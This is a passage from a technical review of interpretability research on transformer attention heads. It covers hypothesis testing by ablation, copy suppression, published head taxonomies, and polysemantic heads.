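The standard account recovered only 35 percent, although its three claims scored much higher when tested separately. In every row, the joint score is within two points of the product of the separate scores (for the first row, 0.51 × 0.79 × 0.90 = 0.36). Claims that each seem roughly right can therefore combine into a poor explanation.

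The first refinement accounts for first-layer heads often attending partly to the current token, which changes that token's representation in a predictable way. The second lets the induction heads match longer sequences of tokens. For example, the model splits "Dursley" into "D", "urs" and "ley", so when "urs" appears again, the heads can match both "D" and "urs" before attending to "ley".

The third hypothesis leaves the previous-token head intact, along with heads 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, which often attend to earlier copies of the current token. It gets the highest score but explains less, because it no longer specifies what those four heads contribute. A hypothesis with nothing marked irrelevant would recover 100 percent without explaining anything.

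For the fourth hypothesis, the researchers replaced this exemption with a specific claim. In the first layer, every copy of a token has the same value vector, so a head that attends to an earlier copy writes the same thing as if it had attended to the current token. They split the output $a$ of heads 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 into two parts:

$$a = b + (a - b)$$

Here $b$ is what the head would output if it attended only to the current token. The researchers kept $b$ from the real text and took the rest of the head's output, $a - b$, from the other text. The score fell by only five points, so most of what these heads contribute to the queries fits the simpler description.

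The fifth hypothesis deals with the previous-token head's irregularities. In "I've", for example, the model splits the apostrophe into two tokens, and the head at "ve" skips them and attends to "I". The researchers wrote a short list of rules for classifying such positions, then replaced the attention there with attention from positions of the same class in other texts. They acknowledge that the rules are partly wrong because they treat different irregularities as interchangeable.

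### Keeping only copy suppression

Head 10.7 in GPT-2 small is a negative name mover in the task with John and Mary, which means it lowers the logits of names. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) argue that this is one case of a general behaviour across ordinary text. For example, after "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love" again. The head attends to the earlier "love" and lowers its logit, which makes "war" more likely.

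To test whether a head performs copy suppression, researchers first looked at the 5 percent of predictions where removing the head did the most harm. In a sample of these, 80 percent met their criteria for copy suppression. The head's weights also fit the description. For 84.7 percent of the vocabulary, attending to a token puts that token among the ten whose logits fall most. When the query is the direction that predicts a token, the head's best match is that same token 95.7 percent of the time.

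To measure how much of the head this explains, the researchers designed an ablation that preserves copy suppression and removes everything else:

1. Split the head's output into one vector for each attended token.
2. Keep the vectors from the 5 percent of these tokens that the model was already predicting most strongly, and replace the others with their averages.
3. From each vector that remains, keep only the part that lowers the attended token's own logit.
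4. Measure how far the model's predictions move from the original, and compare this with mean-ablating the head's whole direct effect.

At "and" in the example, the vector from "love" passes step 2, and step 3 keeps only its push against "love". The score is

$$\text{effect explained} = 1 - \frac{\overline{D}_{preserving}}{\overline{D}_{mean}}$$

where each $\overline{D}$ is the average KL divergence from the intact model's predictions. On OpenWebText, a public recreation of GPT-2's training data, the score was 76.9 percent. Restricting only which tokens count (step 2) gave 95.2 percent, and restricting only what the head writes (step 3) gave 81.1 percent. Most of the unexplained effect therefore comes from what the head writes.

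Some of that remainder may be a looser form of suppression. After "prisons", for instance, the head also lowers the logit of "prison", but step 3 keeps only the direction for "prisons".

The ablation also uses the head's real attention weights for the tokens it keeps, so it doesn't test whether the hypothesis can predict those weights. In a stricter test, McDougall and colleagues recalculated the attention to each token using only how strongly the residual stream predicted that token. Even with the head's outputs unchanged, the score was only 25 percent. Including related words and fitting two parameters for every token in the vocabulary raised it to 61 percent. In 39 of the 57 worst remaining cases, the model attended most to a capitalised word. They conclude that the head has other important functions, but couldn't identify the additional information in its queries.

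Some evidence suggests that copy suppression goes beyond names. On repeated random tokens, head 10.7 does more than any other head in GPT-2 small to lower the logit of the token that induction would predict. *Tracing Facts or Just Copies?*, a 2025 reproducibility study, found that heads that favour a fact the model has learned over a contradictory statement in the prompt also seem to work by general copy suppression.

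### What the percentages need

Both methods compare the damage from removing what the hypothesis leaves out with the damage from removing everything. But the 89 percent for induction and the 76.9 percent for copy suppression aren't comparable. The induction figure comes from tokens chosen because induction is useful there, and the researchers report lower percentages when they include all tokens. The copy suppression figure comes from ordinary text without such a filter. The methods also insert different replacements for what they remove and measure damage differently.

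The measure of damage matters even when everything else stays the same. For head 10.7, the same ablation gives the following scores.

| Measure of damage | Effect explained |
|---|---|
| KL divergence from the original predictions | 76.9% |
| Average change in loss | 82% |
| Average size of the change in loss, ignoring its sign | 45% |

The last two differ because gains and losses can cancel. Suppose removing the head raises the loss by 0.3 on one token and lowers it by 0.1 on another, while the preserving ablation raises it by 0.1 and lowers it by 0.1. The average change under the preserving ablation is zero, so the hypothesis seems to explain 100 percent of the head's effect. If we ignore the signs, the changes add up to 0.2 under the preserving ablation and 0.4 under removal, so the hypothesis explains 50 percent. Cancellation is a concern for 10.7 because it makes almost as many predictions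 worse as better.

A percentage is also hard to interpret without a baseline. When McDougall and colleagues applied their ablations to the other heads in the last three layers, many scored over 50 percent, although head 10.7 scored highest. If an unrelated head would score 50 percent, 10.7 is only about 54 percent of the way from there to a perfect score. The baseline may be high because step 2 keeps the tokens to which the model already assigns high probability, and KL divergence is most sensitive to changes in those tokens. The test could therefore preserve much of the measured effect of any head.

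### Can a language model grade a description?

Scrubbing and tailored ablations require a researcher to turn each label into a detailed experiment. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023) automated the process by using GPT-4 to write and score an explanation for every neuron in GPT-2. The scoring model uses only the explanation to predict how active the neuron will be on each token. The score measures how closely these predictions match the neuron's real activity.

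*Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) applied this idea to heads that help activate neurons that predict a particular token. The researchers gave GPT-4 a description of when a head is active and had it predict the head's activity on new prompts. To guard against the illusion found in BERT, they drew prompts from The Pile, a mixture of many smaller datasets. Each set of top prompts came from at least two of these datasets, though two wouldn't have been enough to reveal all three patterns of neuron 221.

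He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, scored descriptions of small artificial heads that they had trained to reproduce the attention layers of Pythia-160M. Scores were lower in deeper layers. The researchers suggest that heads in those layers may have more unrelated meanings, or that the grader may be bad at following long-distance connections. A low score can therefore reflect a weakness in the grader. Bau Lab's *Automated Interpretability* notes that scores for neurons also drop sharply as the model being explained gets larger.

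He and colleagues scored descriptions on the texts where each head was most active, which can't show how much of the head's other activity a description misses. If a head is active on 1,000 tokens and its label predicts only the 100 strongest cases, the label would score perfectly on the top examples but miss the other 900. A fair test also needs weaker examples and texts where the head is inactive, drawn from several kinds of writing.

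Luger and colleagues suggest having a model check a description against every example in a dataset. They couldn't do this for a head known for selecting answers to multiple-choice questions, because they had no description precise enough to test. None of its strongest examples on ordinary text were multiple-choice questions. The head seemed to copy whatever content the model had marked as relevant, but the researchers had examined only a few cases.

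Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, avoid the need for a grader by writing each description as a program. They show a language model examples of a head's attention and ask for Python code that predicts the attention pattern from the text alone. The score is the overlap between the real weights $A$ and the predicted weights $\hat{A}$:

$$\frac{\sum_{ij}\min(A_{ij}, \hat{A}_{ij})}{\sum_{ij}\max(A_{ij}, \hat{A}_{ij})}$$

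Researchers wrote one program for each head in four models, 1,664 in all, and tested them on new stories from the same collection of simple children's stories. For 95.8 percent of heads in GPT-2 small, the best match was a program written for a different head, so a program can fit a head without being specific to it. Choosing the best program from the whole library raised the average score from 0.46 to 0.61, according to the paper's appendix, though the main text gives 0.69.

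Attention sinks can inflate these scores. If a head always puts 0.9 of its attention on the first token and 0.1 on an informative one, a program that always picks the first token scores 0.9 / 1.1 = 0.82 even though it misses the informative token. Many of the best-fitting programs for heads in GPT-2 small attend mainly to the first token.

Hayes and colleagues therefore also inserted the programs into the models, replacing the heads' attention patterns but keeping their OV circuits. They started with the heads that the programs fit best, and compared the results with those from inserting wrong-category programs and from zeroing the heads. Wrong-category programs did far more damage than matching ones. But in TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, the matching programs did no better than zeroing until about a quarter of the heads were replaced. On question-answering tests, the programs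 and zeroing gave nearly the same results until about a third of TinyLlama's heads and half of GPT-2's were replaced. For those heads, preserving the model's accuracy is little evidence that the program is right, since zeroing the heads preserves it too.

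## How were the published lists of head types built?

Researchers have tested few labels as rigorously as the copy suppression label for head 10.7. Most labels come from papers that sort many heads into types at once, and the meaning of each type depends on the rule used to assign heads to it.

### Positional, syntactic and rare-word heads

Voita and colleagues chose which heads to study before they chose the categories. They ranked the 48 encoder heads in their translation models by layer-wise relevance propagation, which traces the logit of the model's top choice backwards and divides it among the components. In each layer, a few heads got most of the relevance. They examined the attention patterns of the top-ranked heads and identified three functions: attending to a neighbouring word, following a grammatical relation, and attending to rare words. Because the categories came from the top-ranked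 heads, a low-ranked head with some other regular behaviour was unlikely to add a fourth type.

The first two types have the cutoffs described earlier (90 percent of largest weights on one relative position, and a 10 percent improvement over a positional baseline), but the third has none. In every model, one head in the first layer had far more relevance than the rest of its layer, and it tended to point at the least frequent token in the sentence. In the model trained on film subtitles, this head picked the rarest token 66 percent of the time and one of the two rarest 83 percent of the time, excluding sentences made up only of very common tokens.

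Voita and colleagues then asked whether the model needed the heads they hadn't labelled. They multiplied each head's output by a gate $g_h$ and continued training with a penalty on open gates:

$$\text{loss} = \text{translation loss} + \lambda \sum_h P(g_h \neq 0)$$

Increasing $\lambda$ closes more gates. On the WMT corpus, a model with only 10 of its 48 encoder heads left scored within 0.15 points of the full model on BLEU, a standard 0-to-100 measure of translation quality. On subtitles, a model with 4 heads left scored within 0.25 points. A subtitle model pruned to 17 heads still had heads of every type.

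The paper concludes that specialised heads are pruned last. This result is better evidence that the model needs those heads' functions than that it needs the particular heads that first performed them. The encoder's weights kept training while the gates closed, whereas causal head gating freezes the weights. As the number of heads fell, some functions moved to other heads, and positional heads also began to track grammatical relations.

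Pruning also doesn't show that the removed heads were useless from the start. When Voita and colleagues pruned the WMT model from 144 heads to 26 across all three kinds of attention, BLEU fell from 29.6 to 28.9, but a model trained from scratch with the same 26 heads reached only 28.4. *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026) finds a similar surplus in a simplified theoretical model. With $H$ heads and $F$ hidden features to detect, about $H - F$ heads can be removed without serious loss, which leaves roughly one per feature.

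### BERT's heads as classifiers

In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) sorted BERT's 144 heads in two ways, first by measuring their average attention on 1,000 Wikipedia passages. Four heads put more than half of their attention on the previous token, and five put more than half on the next one. In layers 6 to 10, over half of all attention went to the separator token.

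Averaging attention weights can give a different result from Voita and colleagues' count of largest weights. For example, a head that puts all its attention on the previous token 60 percent of the time, and none on it otherwise, gives that token more than half its attention on average but fails the 90 percent rule.

To test heads for grammatical relations, Clark and colleagues treated each head as a classifier that needs no training. They took the other word that received the most attention from a given word as the head's prediction. They scored these predictions on newspaper text with annotated grammar and compared the best head for each relation with the best baseline that always picks the word at a fixed position relative to the given word.

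| From | To | Best head | Best fixed position |
|---|---|---|---|
| "the" and similar words | their noun | 94.3% | 51.7% |
| direct object | its verb | 86.8% | 40.0% |
| particle ("up" in "give up") | its verb | 99.1% | 91.4% |
| noun used as a modifier | the noun it modifies | 70.4% | 70.2% |
| any word | the word it depends on | 34.5% | 26.3% |

The table's highest accuracy is for particles, but this is much less impressive than the result for direct objects because position alone is nearly enough to solve the particle task. One head was the most accurate for four of the listed relations, including adjectives and auxiliary verbs.

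Another head linked mentions of the same person or thing. It chose a correct earlier mention 65 percent of the time, compared with 52 percent for picking the nearest mention with the same main word and 69 percent for a system of hand-written rules.

The direct-object head mostly attended to the separator when the current word wasn't a noun. Clark and colleagues suggest that the separator gives a head somewhere to attend when its function doesn't apply, much like an attention sink. If so, "separator head" and "direct-object head" can both describe the same head, depending on the current word.

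### A statistical rule that allows several roles

Pande, Budhraja and colleagues (2021), in *The heads hypothesis*, objected that every role had its own scoring rule and that averages ignored variation between texts. They proposed one score for all roles. Each role defines a set $S$ of tokens that a head with that role should attend to. For an input of $|I|$ tokens, the score at position $i$ compares the average attention on $S$ with the average over the whole input. Since the weights sum to 1, it simplifies to

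$$\beta = \frac{|I|}{|S|} \sum_{j \in S} A_{ij}$$

A head that spreads its attention evenly scores 1. For a head to hold a role, its mean score over 1,000 inputs must be significantly above 3. This rules out heads whose average is high only because of a few unusual texts. The researchers test each role separately, so a head can hold several or none.

Suppose the input has 40 tokens. A head puts 0.5 of its attention on the five tokens within two places of the current one and 0.2 on two delimiters (BERT's start and separator tokens). Its local score is 40/5 × 0.5 = 4, and its delimiter score is 40/2 × 0.2 = 4, so the head gets both labels.

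Across BERT models fine-tuned for four tasks, an average of 73 percent of heads were delimiter heads and only 9 percent had no role. Of the syntactic heads, 71 percent were also local. On a question-answering task, one head had eight of nine narrower roles.

The rule causes some of this overlap. In the 40-token example, a head reaches a score of 3 with only 15 percent of its attention on the two delimiters, and in a 100-token input it needs 6 percent. The score also has no positional baseline, so a head that always attends to a neighbour gets a higher syntactic score whenever that neighbour happens to be grammatically related. Pande and colleagues attribute the overlap between local and syntactic heads to related words often being close together.

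The formula doesn't seem to fit the published block role. A block head attends to tokens in its own sentence in a two-sentence input. If the sentences have $a$ and $b$ tokens, a perfect block head scores $(a+b)/a$ on tokens in the first and $(a+b)/b$ on tokens in the second, which averages to 2 over all the tokens. That is below the threshold, yet the paper reports block heads on all three two-sentence tasks. The researchers must have counted or averaged tokens in a way that the printed formula doesn't show.

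### The four-stage survey

These three papers each applied their own rules to the models they studied. *Attention Heads of Large Language Models* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) instead collected types that other researchers had already named. The journal *Patterns* published a version of this survey in 2025. The survey covers decoder-only language models, although its list includes the three types that Voita and colleagues named in translation encoders.

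Zheng and colleagues sort the types into four stages, which they base on theories of how people solve problems.

| Stage | What its heads are meant to do | Types placed there |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge recalling | Bring in knowledge stored in the weights | memory, constant, single-letter, negative |
| In-context identification | Find structure, grammar and meaning in the prompt | previous-token, positional, rare-word, duplicate-token, retrieval, syntactic, subword-merging, name mover (also backup and negative), letter mover, context, content gatherer, sentiment summariser, semantic induction, subject, relation |
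| Latent reasoning | Combine the information and draw conclusions | induction, in-context, function-vector, summary reader, truthfulness, accuracy, consistency, vulnerable, correct-letter, iteration, successor, inhibition |
| Expression preparation | Turn the result into an answer | mixed, amplification, correct, coherence, faithfulness |

The category given to a head is sometimes hard to justify from its description. For example, a constant head spreads its attention evenly over the options of a multiple-choice question. Zheng and colleagues count this as recalling knowledge, even though the options are in the prompt.

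They also divide the methods for discovering heads into two groups. *Modeling-free* methods change an activation and observe the output, as in ablation, activation patching, and adding or subtracting a direction. Some *modeling-required* methods train a new probe or simplified transformer, while others only define a new score.

One such score is for negative heads, which lean towards "No" in yes-or-no questions. At each position in the prompt, if a head puts weight $a_Y$ on "Yes" and $a_N$ on "No", it adds

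$$(a_Y + a_N)\,\log\frac{a_N}{a_Y}$$

to its score. Weights of 0.1 and 0.3 add 0.44, and swapping them adds −0.44.

This calculation is a model only in a loose sense. It trains nothing and needs only an ordinary run, so it is more like an ablation than a trained probe. The division also has no category for reading weights directly. Zheng and colleagues list the work of Elhage and colleagues under training simplified models, which describes the models Elhage's team studied but not how the team analysed them.

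### Are the stages real?

The survey contains no experiment that tests the stages. The main support for treating them as properties of models is that they roughly match depth. Recalling heads are mostly in shallow and middle layers, and expression heads are mostly in deep ones. Zheng and colleagues say this pattern holds in most cases, but that models sometimes return to an earlier stage in deep layers.

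A head's depth is weak evidence for the four-stage framework, because heads that act directly on the answer tend to be late in any network where later layers use the results of earlier ones. The framework also lets a model move between stages in any order and skip the last one, so it's difficult to think of a result that would contradict it.

The survey's account of the task with John and Mary shows the problem. Name movers first carry both names to the final position, then inhibition heads suppress "John", and then an amplification head boosts "Mary". Path-patching experiments showed nearly the reverse order, with the S-inhibition heads acting before the name movers. None of the 26 heads in that circuit is an amplification head, a type that comes from research on multiple-choice questions. In the survey's account, subject and relation heads also recall knowledge, although its taxonomy puts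 them under in-context identification.

Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that the stages may overlap. Ma and colleagues also conclude that models organise reasoning much as people do, but they chose their cognitive functions in advance, so finding heads that match those functions doesn't independently test the conclusion. Researchers could test it better by assigning heads to stages on some tasks, predicting which heads should affect which others on new tasks, and checking the predictions by patching. Until someone runs such a test, the stages are best treated as a way of arranging the literature.

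### Ten types and their criteria

The table compares ten types by what a head must do to qualify.

| Type | Criterion | Based on | Model | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positional (Voita and colleagues) | Largest weight on one relative position at least 90% of the time | pattern | translation encoders | parallel text |
| Rare-word (Voita and colleagues) | Points to the least frequent tokens, no cutoff | pattern | translation encoders | parallel text |
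| Syntactic (Clark and colleagues) | Most-attended word has a given relation more often than a fixed position does | pattern | BERT | annotated newspaper text |
| Delimiter (Pande and colleagues) | Mean attention on delimiters significantly above 3 times the average | pattern | fine-tuned BERT | four language tasks |
| Induction (Olsson and colleagues) | Prefix matching and copying | pattern and output | transformer language models | random tokens |
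| Copying (Elhage and colleagues) | Mostly positive eigenvalues in the full OV circuit | weights | small models without MLP layers | none |
| Retrieval (Wu and colleagues) | Largest weight on the needle token being written, score above 0.1 | pattern and model's answer | four model families | hidden sentences in long texts |
| Retrieval-transition (Patel and colleagues) | Largest weight on a needle token that the written token translates, score at least 0.01 | pattern and model's answer | Qwen2.5, Phi3.5, Llama 3.1 | the same test across languages |
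| Name mover (Wang and colleagues) | Attends to the right name, copies it and raises its logit directly | task role | GPT-2 small | sentences with two names |
| Function-vector (Yin and Steinhardt) | Average output restores answers after the examples are shuffled | causal effect | 12 language models | 37 few-shot tasks |

Only the last two criteria require an intervention on the model. A head can meet any of the others without affecting a single prediction.

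### One head under two names

In *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model*, Vig and Belinkov (2019) described several heads in GPT-2 small. Three years later, five of those heads appeared in the John and Mary circuit under other names.

| Head | Vig and Belinkov's description | Name in the circuit |
|---|---|---|
| 4.11 | attends to the previous token | previous-token head |
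| 8.6 | attends to items in lists | S-inhibition head |
| 10.10 | from an acronym to the phrase it stands for | backup name mover |
| 11.2 | from a comma to the place name before it | backup name mover |
| 11.10 | from the end of a noun phrase to its main noun | negative name mover |

The descriptions agree only for head 4.11. For the last three heads, Vig and Belinkov read the Wikipedia sentences that produced each head's largest attention weights, while the names of the circuit's heads come from one artificial task. Both descriptions of a head could be correct, but neither method shows whether they refer to one broad behaviour or two unrelated ones.

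Without a positional baseline, even head 4.11, the most reliable previous-token head in GPT-2 small, would look like the model's best syntactic head. Vig and Belinkov also measured how much of each head's attention connects grammatically related words. Head 4.11 had the highest share in the model, 42 percent, but its attention hardly changed with the content of the text. Adjacent words in their sentences are related 42 percent of the time, so a head can get this score by always attending one place back.

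### One name for different criteria

Olsson and colleagues define an induction head as one that passes two tests on repeated random tokens, regardless of how it finds the right position. Zheng and colleagues describe a mechanism in which the head matches the current token against information that a previous-token head has stored.

A head could pass the tests without using this mechanism, for example by getting the position of the earlier copy from a duplicate-token head and attending one place further on. It would then be an induction head by the first definition but not by the second. *The Anxiety of Influence*, a 2026 paper discussed below, uses a third wording that mentions matching and copying but no earlier head.

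"Retrieval" has an even wider range of meanings. Wu and colleagues use it for heads that find a hidden sentence in a long text. Ma and colleagues use it for heads whose outputs help a probe recognise retrieval steps. *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (2026) defines "Retriever" heads as those whose output stays aligned with the *current* token's value vector, and they make up 5.8 to 17.2 percent of heads, depending on the model and dataset. A head that copies from thousands of tokens back would probably fail this last criterion.

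### Categories at different levels

"Copying" describes what an OV circuit does to any token, while "name mover" describes what a head contributes to one task, partly by copying. Head 9.9 fits both labels, so listing them as alternatives would be misleading. Similarly, "negative name mover" describes head 10.7's role in that task, and "copy suppression" describes its behavior more generally.

The survey's list classifies heads in at least four ways: by their attention pattern (positional heads), by the operation they perform (successor heads), by their role in a circuit (name movers), and by whether their activations correlate with true answers (truthfulness heads). One head could be all four types, so we can't infer how many kinds of head a model has from the number of types on such a list.

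### Additions in 2025 and 2026

Recent papers mostly add types by applying a new distinction. *Not All Tokens and Heads Are Equally Important* (2025) sorts heads in LLaVA-1.5, a model that takes images and text, by whether they attend strongly to the image, the system prompt or the rest of the text. *Do Multilingual LLMs have specialized language heads?* (2026) masks heads and groups them as English-specific, Hindi-specific, language-agnostic or miscellaneous. Besides Retrievers, the *Geometric Analysis* paper identifies "Mixer" heads, which stay closer to the attention sink, and "Reset" heads, which favour neither. It compares contributions to a head's output without a fitted cutoff.

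*The Anxiety of Influence* (2026) studies three GPT-2 models and Pythia-160M and proposes a type of head that only tests whether a token has appeared before. It names these heads after Bloom filters, compact data structures that check whether an item belongs to a set. The paper argues that they differ from induction, previous-token and duplicate-token heads. The distinction from duplicate-token heads is the least clear, since those also respond to repeated tokens without completing a pattern.

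Changing the order of a prompt can change how many heads are assigned to a new type. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) finds splitting, transmission and fact-retrieval heads in four models, using prompts that state some facts and ask whether an expression is true. Reordering the prompt raised the number of splitting heads in Qwen3-8B from 66 to 116 and lowered the number of transmission heads from 129 to 114. All three types still appeared in every model under both orders.

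To test whether their retrieval-transition heads should count as a separate type, Patel and colleagues masked the top 25 heads of each kind in Llama 3.1 8B. The table shows percent accuracy on MMLU-ProX, a multilingual exam.

| Heads masked | English | Chinese | German | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.6 | 31.4 | 30.9 | 13.3 |
| Random | 41.7 | 28.9 | 22.9 | 12.7 |
| Retrieval | 17.0 | 20.7 | 12.7 | 3.3 |
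| Retrieval-transition | 11.4 | 24.8 | 2.4 | 3.5 |

Masking the new type did more damage in English and German, less in Chinese, and about the same in Swahili. Each question and its answer were in the same language, so the model had nothing to translate. The name "retrieval-transition" accurately describes the test used to find these heads, but they must also do something that matters when the model doesn't need to switch languages.

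## Can one head have several functions, or one function several heads?

One attention head can carry out several unrelated behaviours, and several heads can share a single behaviour. Heads may therefore be the wrong things to classify, in which case a list of head types would not be useful. Surveys of whole models found many heads with more than one apparent role, but the counts depended on how finely the researchers divided the roles. Luger and colleagues instead studied a few heads of Claude 3.5 Haiku closely. Their tool, HeadVis, shows where a head attends across a large sample of ordinary text, and which learned features account for its attention and its output.

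### Attributing attention and output to features

HeadVis uses Kamath and colleagues' method, which splits an attention score into terms for pairs of query and key features. They applied it to the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Mary Sue. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt Mary", which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "Sue".

Two separate interactions draw attention from the last "Mary" to "Sue". A query feature for the token "Mary" interacts with a key feature for the token after "Mary", and a feature for the names of aunts and uncles appears on both sides and interacts with itself. With invented numbers, the terms might look like this:

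| Query feature | Key: token after "Mary" | Key: name of an aunt or uncle |
|---|---|---|
| Current token is "Mary" | 3 | 0 |
| Name of an aunt or uncle | 0 | 2 |

The terms add up to a score of 5 for "Sue". If the text also mentioned a neighbour called Mary Jones, "Jones" would have only the "token after Mary" feature and would score 3. After the softmax, "Sue" would get about 7.4 times as much attention as "Jones", since $e^{5-3} \approx 7.4$.

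Kamath and colleagues saw no strong contributions from the two cross terms, shown here as zeros. With these zeros, the head's QK circuit must have a rank of at least 2. A rank-1 circuit would compare a single direction at the query with a single direction at the key, so every entry in the table would be a row number times a column number. Because the 3 and the 2 are nonzero, both cross terms would then be nonzero too. The real heads combined even more interactions, including a general tendency to attend to names.

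OV attribution does the same for a head's output. Suppose a feature at the attended token $j$ has strength $g$ and direction $d$, and a feature at the query position $i$ has strength $s$ and direction $e$. The head's contribution to the link between them is

$$A_{ij}\; g\, s\; e^T W_{OV}\, d$$

In this example, the two features might represent the token "Sue" and a prediction of "Sue". Computing this number for every head in a layer shows which heads carry the information.

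### A head with three behaviours

Earlier work had identified an early-layer head as a line-width head, which helps the model track the length of a line of text. Luger and colleagues found that the same head has three behaviours on ordinary text.

| Behaviour | Attends from | Attends to |
|---|---|---|
| Line breaks | a line break | the previous line break |
| Years | "776" in "1776" | "1" |
| Split words | "ability" in "interpretability" | "interpret" |

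These three behaviours covered most of the examples they looked at. To check whether the head itself treats the three cases differently, they collected its queries, keys and outputs for the token pairs that produced the largest outputs. They applied principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most, to these vectors. The three behaviours formed separate clusters in the queries, the keys and the outputs.

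The clusters are good evidence that the head has several functions, but they don't prove it. PCA can miss a direction with little variance that strongly affects the attention score. Clusters can also reflect similarities between tokens rather than different functions. For example, the line-break pairs all consist of nearly identical tokens, so they could form a separate cluster even if the head only copied whatever it attended to. Luger and colleagues suggest testing this more directly by finding weights for three new heads that each have one of the behaviours and together reproduce the original head's output.

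Even a well-supported label can misstate the range of a head's behaviour. The model's tokenizer splits every year from 1000 to 1999 into "1" and a three-digit ending. When the researchers varied the year in a fixed prompt, the head's attention linked the two parts strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986. The earlier attention patterns had not revealed this limit, and the feature attributions had suggested that the head links the parts in all years from 1000 to 1999.

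Researchers found causal evidence that head 1.4 of a four-layer model without MLP layers has several behaviours. They sorted about 5 million rows of its attention patterns, from 5,000 samples of web text and code, and labelled a row only if one behaviour accounted for at least 95 percent of it. Attention to the last few tokens was the most common behaviour, followed by idle attention to the tokens that mark the start and end of a text. Many rows did not fit any category.

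The researchers then wrote code prompts for three of the behaviours. At the position where each behaviour should occur, they forced the head to attend only to the start token.

| Behaviour | Correct token ranked first, intact | Head redirected | Probability of correct token, intact | Head redirected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induction | 93% | 25% | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| From an indented line break to one with a larger indent | 100% | 4% | 0.55 | 0.11 |
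| Attention to recent tokens | 100% | 80% | 0.87 | 0.40 |

Redirecting the head at other positions in the same prompts had little effect. The model therefore relies on this head for all three behaviours, at least in prompts like these.

### A head that may have only one behaviour

A head with one general behaviour can also appear to have many. Kamath and colleagues found heads that help Claude 3.5 Haiku answer multiple-choice questions. In one prompt, the model had to choose the year World War II ended. A "correct answer" feature was active at "1945", and the heads attended there from the end of the prompt and copied that option's letter. Moving the feature to a wrong option changed the model's answer.

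Luger and colleagues found that one of these answer-selection heads also acts on ordinary text, when the model classifies sentiment or follows a dialogue between two speakers. The head uses different features for each task. For example, the query feature for multiple-choice questions never appears together with the key feature for sentiment.

This looks like a polysemantic head, but PCA showed one continuous cloud instead of clusters, and the OV circuit always copied content from the attended token. The researchers therefore checked whether the head's key matrix treats the different features as the same thing. A small invented matrix shows how it could:

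$$W_K = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The feature directions (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) are at right angles in the residual stream, but this matrix turns both into the key (1, 0). A head with this matrix can't distinguish them, even though other components can.

Similarly, after multiplication by the answer-selection head's matrix, the features closest to the "correct answer" feature were other markers of relevant content, although they were nearly at right angles to it in the residual stream. The researchers found the same pattern on the query side. When they repeated the test on the line-width head, the features closest to a year feature were all about years.

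Closeness alone would be weak evidence, because some of the 10 million features HeadVis uses will be close by chance. If the keys had 128 dimensions, the nearest of 10 million random directions would typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.45 to any given direction, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means at right angles. The evidence therefore depends on whether the nearest features share a meaning, which the researchers judged from a handful of examples. Their best guess is that the head has one behaviour, copying content marked as relevant, but they aren't fully convinced.

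### A head with a partly explained behaviour

The head that attended from a country's name to the one foreign city in a list is even harder to classify. Luger and colleagues first noticed the pattern in a text about basketball, where the head attended to "Kidd" from "Knicks" but not from "Nets", although Jason Kidd is best known as a Nets player. In a sentence they wrote themselves, the head attended from "Madrid" to "Messi" rather than to "Modrić", who did play for Real Madrid.

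To find out why, the researchers computed the head's query for each country and its key for each city, subtracted the average query and the average key, and compared directions. A country and its own cities have a mean cosine similarity of +0.17 in the residual stream. The head's query and key matrices change this to −0.47, and give a country and foreign cities a similarity of +0.01. The head therefore lowers the scores of a country's own cities, which leaves the foreign city with the most attention. It doesn't seem to match countries with foreign cities in particular, so the researchers call the behaviour same-set suppression. Subtracting the averages removes anything that all countries or all cities share, so these figures can't show why the head attends to places at all.

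The explanation also fits the head's attention from "Ivory" to "a" in the text about Zambia. The feature pair that contributed most to that score was Ivory Coast at the query and Zambia at the key. But the researchers could recognise the line-width head's three behaviours in example after example once they knew them, and they couldn't do the same for this head. They think they have isolated part of what the head does with places, so it is unclear whether it has one broad behaviour or several.

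### Why a polysemantic head doesn't need superposition

In superposition, a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them nearly perpendicular directions. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that superposition is only one possible reason a neuron or head responds to unrelated things.

Heads can avoid superposition more easily than neurons because they can write in more directions. A neuron in an MLP layer always adds the same vector to the residual stream, multiplied by how active the neuron is. A head can write in as many independent directions as it has dimensions, often 64 or 128. For example, if a neuron responded to both years and line breaks, it would write in the same direction for both, while a head could use a separate direction for each.

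| Input | Neuron writes | Head writes |
|---|---|---|
| Year | (1, 1) | (1, 0) |
| Line break | (1, 1) | (0, 1) |

A later component can use the head's output alone to distinguish which of the two occurred, but with the neuron it would also need the outputs of other neurons. Luger and colleagues conclude that a polysemantic neuron always involves superposition, while a polysemantic head may not. They haven't determined whether the line-width head does.

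The claim about neurons depends on the definition of superposition. Suppose two neurons compute $a + b$ and $a - b$, where $a$ and $b$ are the strengths of two features. Both neurons respond to both features, and a later component needs both neurons to recover either feature. But there are only two features for two neurons, and the features' directions are at right angles, so this isn't superposition under the definition above. The point about heads holds under either definition.

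### One behaviour spread over several heads

Attention superposition is the hypothesis that one attention behaviour is spread over several heads, none of which shows it alone. In an invented example, a model must complete "keep in mind", "keep at bay" and "keep under wraps" with only two heads. When head 1 attends to "keep", it adds 10 to the logit of "mind" and 7 to that of "wraps". Head 2 adds 10 to "bay" and 7 to "wraps".

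| Current word | Heads attending to "keep" | "mind" | "bay" | "wraps" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| in | 1 | 10 | 0 | 7 |
| at | 2 | 0 | 10 | 7 |
| under | 1 and 2 | 10 | 10 | 14 |

The right word always gets the highest logit, so two heads carry out three behaviours. But a researcher who studied one head at a time would find a "mind" head and a "bay" head, and might dismiss the effect on "wraps" as noise.

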